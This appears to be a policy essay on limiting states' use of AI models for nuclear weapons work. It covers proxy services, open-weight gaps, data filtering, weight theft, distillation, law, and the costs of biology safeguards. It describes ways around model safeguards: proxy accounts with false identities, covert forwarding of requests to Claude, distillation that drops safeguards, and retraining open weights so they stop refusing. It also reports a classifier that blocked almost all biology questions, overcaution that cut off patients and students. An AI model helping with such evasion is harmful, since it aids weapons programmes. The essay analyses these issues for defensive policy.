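Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but people there can reach it through proxy services, which send their requests through accounts in permitted countries. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment details. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

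Some people got past the country limits by accident, because they had no reason to think they were using an American model. Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models'. One of those customers was handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. Another, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage.

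Country limits still have some value because they make models harder to access. A secret programme that uses a proxy to get around them has to trust the proxy's operator, who may keep copies of the conversations and sell them. That risk is more serious for Iran's nuclear scientists than for most users, because the conversations could expose secret work.

Giving the strongest models only to users a company has checked is probably more effective. Anthropic hasn't observed any large-scale attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. The restriction may be part of the reason, though Anthropic doesn't claim this. But identity checks work best against people who use false identities, and a scientist at a respected university who also works for a government has genuine credentials.

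### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures applies to an open-weight model running on a state's own computers. How much help they can keep from a state therefore depends largely on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best commercial ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available commercial model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

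Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look better than it is. Raschka's figure may therefore be somewhat too low, and it leaves out any stronger models that companies haven't released.

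None of these estimates measures help with nuclear weapons. But even a ten-month gap would be short compared with a nuclear programme that takes seven or seventeen years. Even if American companies blocked every dangerous request, a state could still use a model about as good as the ones those companies sold several months earlier.

The gap is more useful as a warning. If government testers found that a new commercial model could solve a problem that had held back weapons programmes, they might have a few months before an open-weight model could do the same. In that time they could alert inspectors or tighten controls on particular equipment, but they could not build a new detection system.

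The US government considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, gives examples of work that a ban would put at risk. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a Māori broadcaster builds speech models that no company would find profitable.

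A ban on open-weight models in one country would also do little to stop Iran or North Korea. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so an American ban would at most have moved them from the second-best family of models to the best one. A ban could make a large difference only if China joined.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. A developer who plans to publish the weights could instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data.

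Filtering training data works to some extent in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the data they used to train fairly small models. The models did about as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also largely resisted learning the missing material when the researchers later trained them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of it. But they could still use the information if someone included it in the conversation.

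Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The previous version had scored 33%, so improvements in general ability raised the score much more than the filter lowered it, probably because hacking draws on ordinary programming skills.

A developer could remove documents about nuclear weapon design from a model's training data with little loss to anyone, but a weapons programme also needs metallurgy, electronics and computing, which are part of ordinary engineering. Without knowledge of those fields, the model would be useless to most of its legitimate users.

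Filtering training data also removes the knowledge that a state is least likely to need from a model. North Korea has its own test results and design records, and Iran had an archive of weapons research long before language models existed. A government can give such documents to a model directly or train it on them. A lone amateur has nothing comparable, so filtering protects much better against amateurs than against states.

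### Theft

A state that wanted something better than an open-weight model could try to steal a commercial one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security according to the attackers a developer could stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and malicious insiders |
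| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND thought it would take years to reach SL5, and that companies would need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's recommendations follow a similar scale. For models that reach its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, it asks developers to guard against opportunistic theft. It suggests security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace leading specialists in new chemical and biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. It wants the models that could automate research protected even from users backed by "top-tier states". SL4 would not reliably provide that protection if such a state made the theft a priority. Anthropic's own plan includes research into unconventional ways of stopping the world's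 best-resourced attackers, which suggests that existing methods aren't good enough.

North Korea is a serious threat to the security of model weights. The FBI attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 to North Korean hackers, and North Koreans have experience getting hired by foreign companies. But the weights of a leading model are very large files, so a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how quickly data can leave the systems that hold them.

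It is less clear that North Korea would bother to steal a model. A successful theft would currently give it a model about three months ahead of one it can download for free. Theft would become much more attractive if companies kept far stronger models to themselves, or if developers stopped publishing weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is a way to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. A developer collects a strong model's answers to many requests and trains another model to imitate them. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

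Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of doing it to Claude without permission. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 23 million by Moonshot.

Iran and North Korea wouldn't need to distill Claude themselves. Moonshot publishes the weights of its best models, so if distillation improved them, anyone who downloads them benefits. Distillation may be one reason open-weight models follow so closely behind closed ones. But the number of exchanges with Claude doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from them, and Anthropic competes with the companies it is accusing.

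When another company trains a model on Claude's answers, Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. In Anthropic's experiments, models trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the answers contained little about either subject. General reasoning ability seems to carry over, and it is useful for almost everything.

Classifiers may still limit what distillation can copy. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. Strong safeguards on a commercial service could therefore reduce what a weapons laboratory can get from an open-weight model, but only if other leading companies have them too.

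### What the law requires

US federal law doesn't require developers to test their models for nuclear risks or to protect them against foreign governments. The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which is voluntary. California and the European Union have binding rules.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Does it cover nuclear weapons? | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
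| Executive Order 14409 | No | Its testing concerns cyber capabilities | Give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get the model |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if a model gives expert-level help | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply | Yes, as one of the risks in the code | Assess and reduce serious risks, and protect the weights |

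Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the executive order has the director of the National Security Agency both help set the classified standard for the cyber tests and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu wants government-funded research centres to act as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

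CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Some of it may need to be secret, for the same reason NNSA's results do. But outsiders can't judge a test without knowing at least what it covers and what happens when a model fails it.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and to do what they have promised. Each violation can bring a fine of up to a million dollars. But developers choose their own thresholds and protections, so a company can still decide that nuclear weapons need no threshold of their own.

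Developers who sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and say which attackers their security is meant to stop. Those attackers must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a government, but they don't have to include hostile states. The EU's AI Act also applies to the most capable open-weight models on the European market, including Chinese ones. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, but it can't retrieve the weights from people who have downloaded them.

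Government testing could do more if it led to action before release. NNSA could tell a company that a planned open-weight model was dangerous, and the company could keep the weights private. For now, this depends on the company's cooperation, and Chinese developers have little reason to send their models to an American weapons agency.

### The cost to science

Safeguards strong enough to hinder a state's experts also hinder other experts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The threat from governments was part of the reason for the block, since US intelligence agencies think several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons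 programmes.

In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, and in its tests the new version blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Patients could again ask Fable 5 about their lab results, and students could again ask about their coursework. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore couldn't yet use the model for their research.

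Those fields are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Scientists developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, by studying components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked all work on toxins would have blocked that research.

Anthropic lets life scientists prove who they are and then use models with looser safeguards. This should help researchers at large companies and well-known universities, who can easily show where they work. It will probably help less in small laboratories and poorer countries, and not at all in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

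False alarms would probably disrupt less legitimate work in nuclear engineering, because far fewer people work in the field, conversations about it are rare, and the classifier targets weapons development. But a much stricter classifier, meant to catch a state's engineers asking about ordinary parts, would also have to flag a large amount of civilian engineering. A weapons laboratory could then switch to an open-weight model, leaving civilian engineers to put up with the false alarms.
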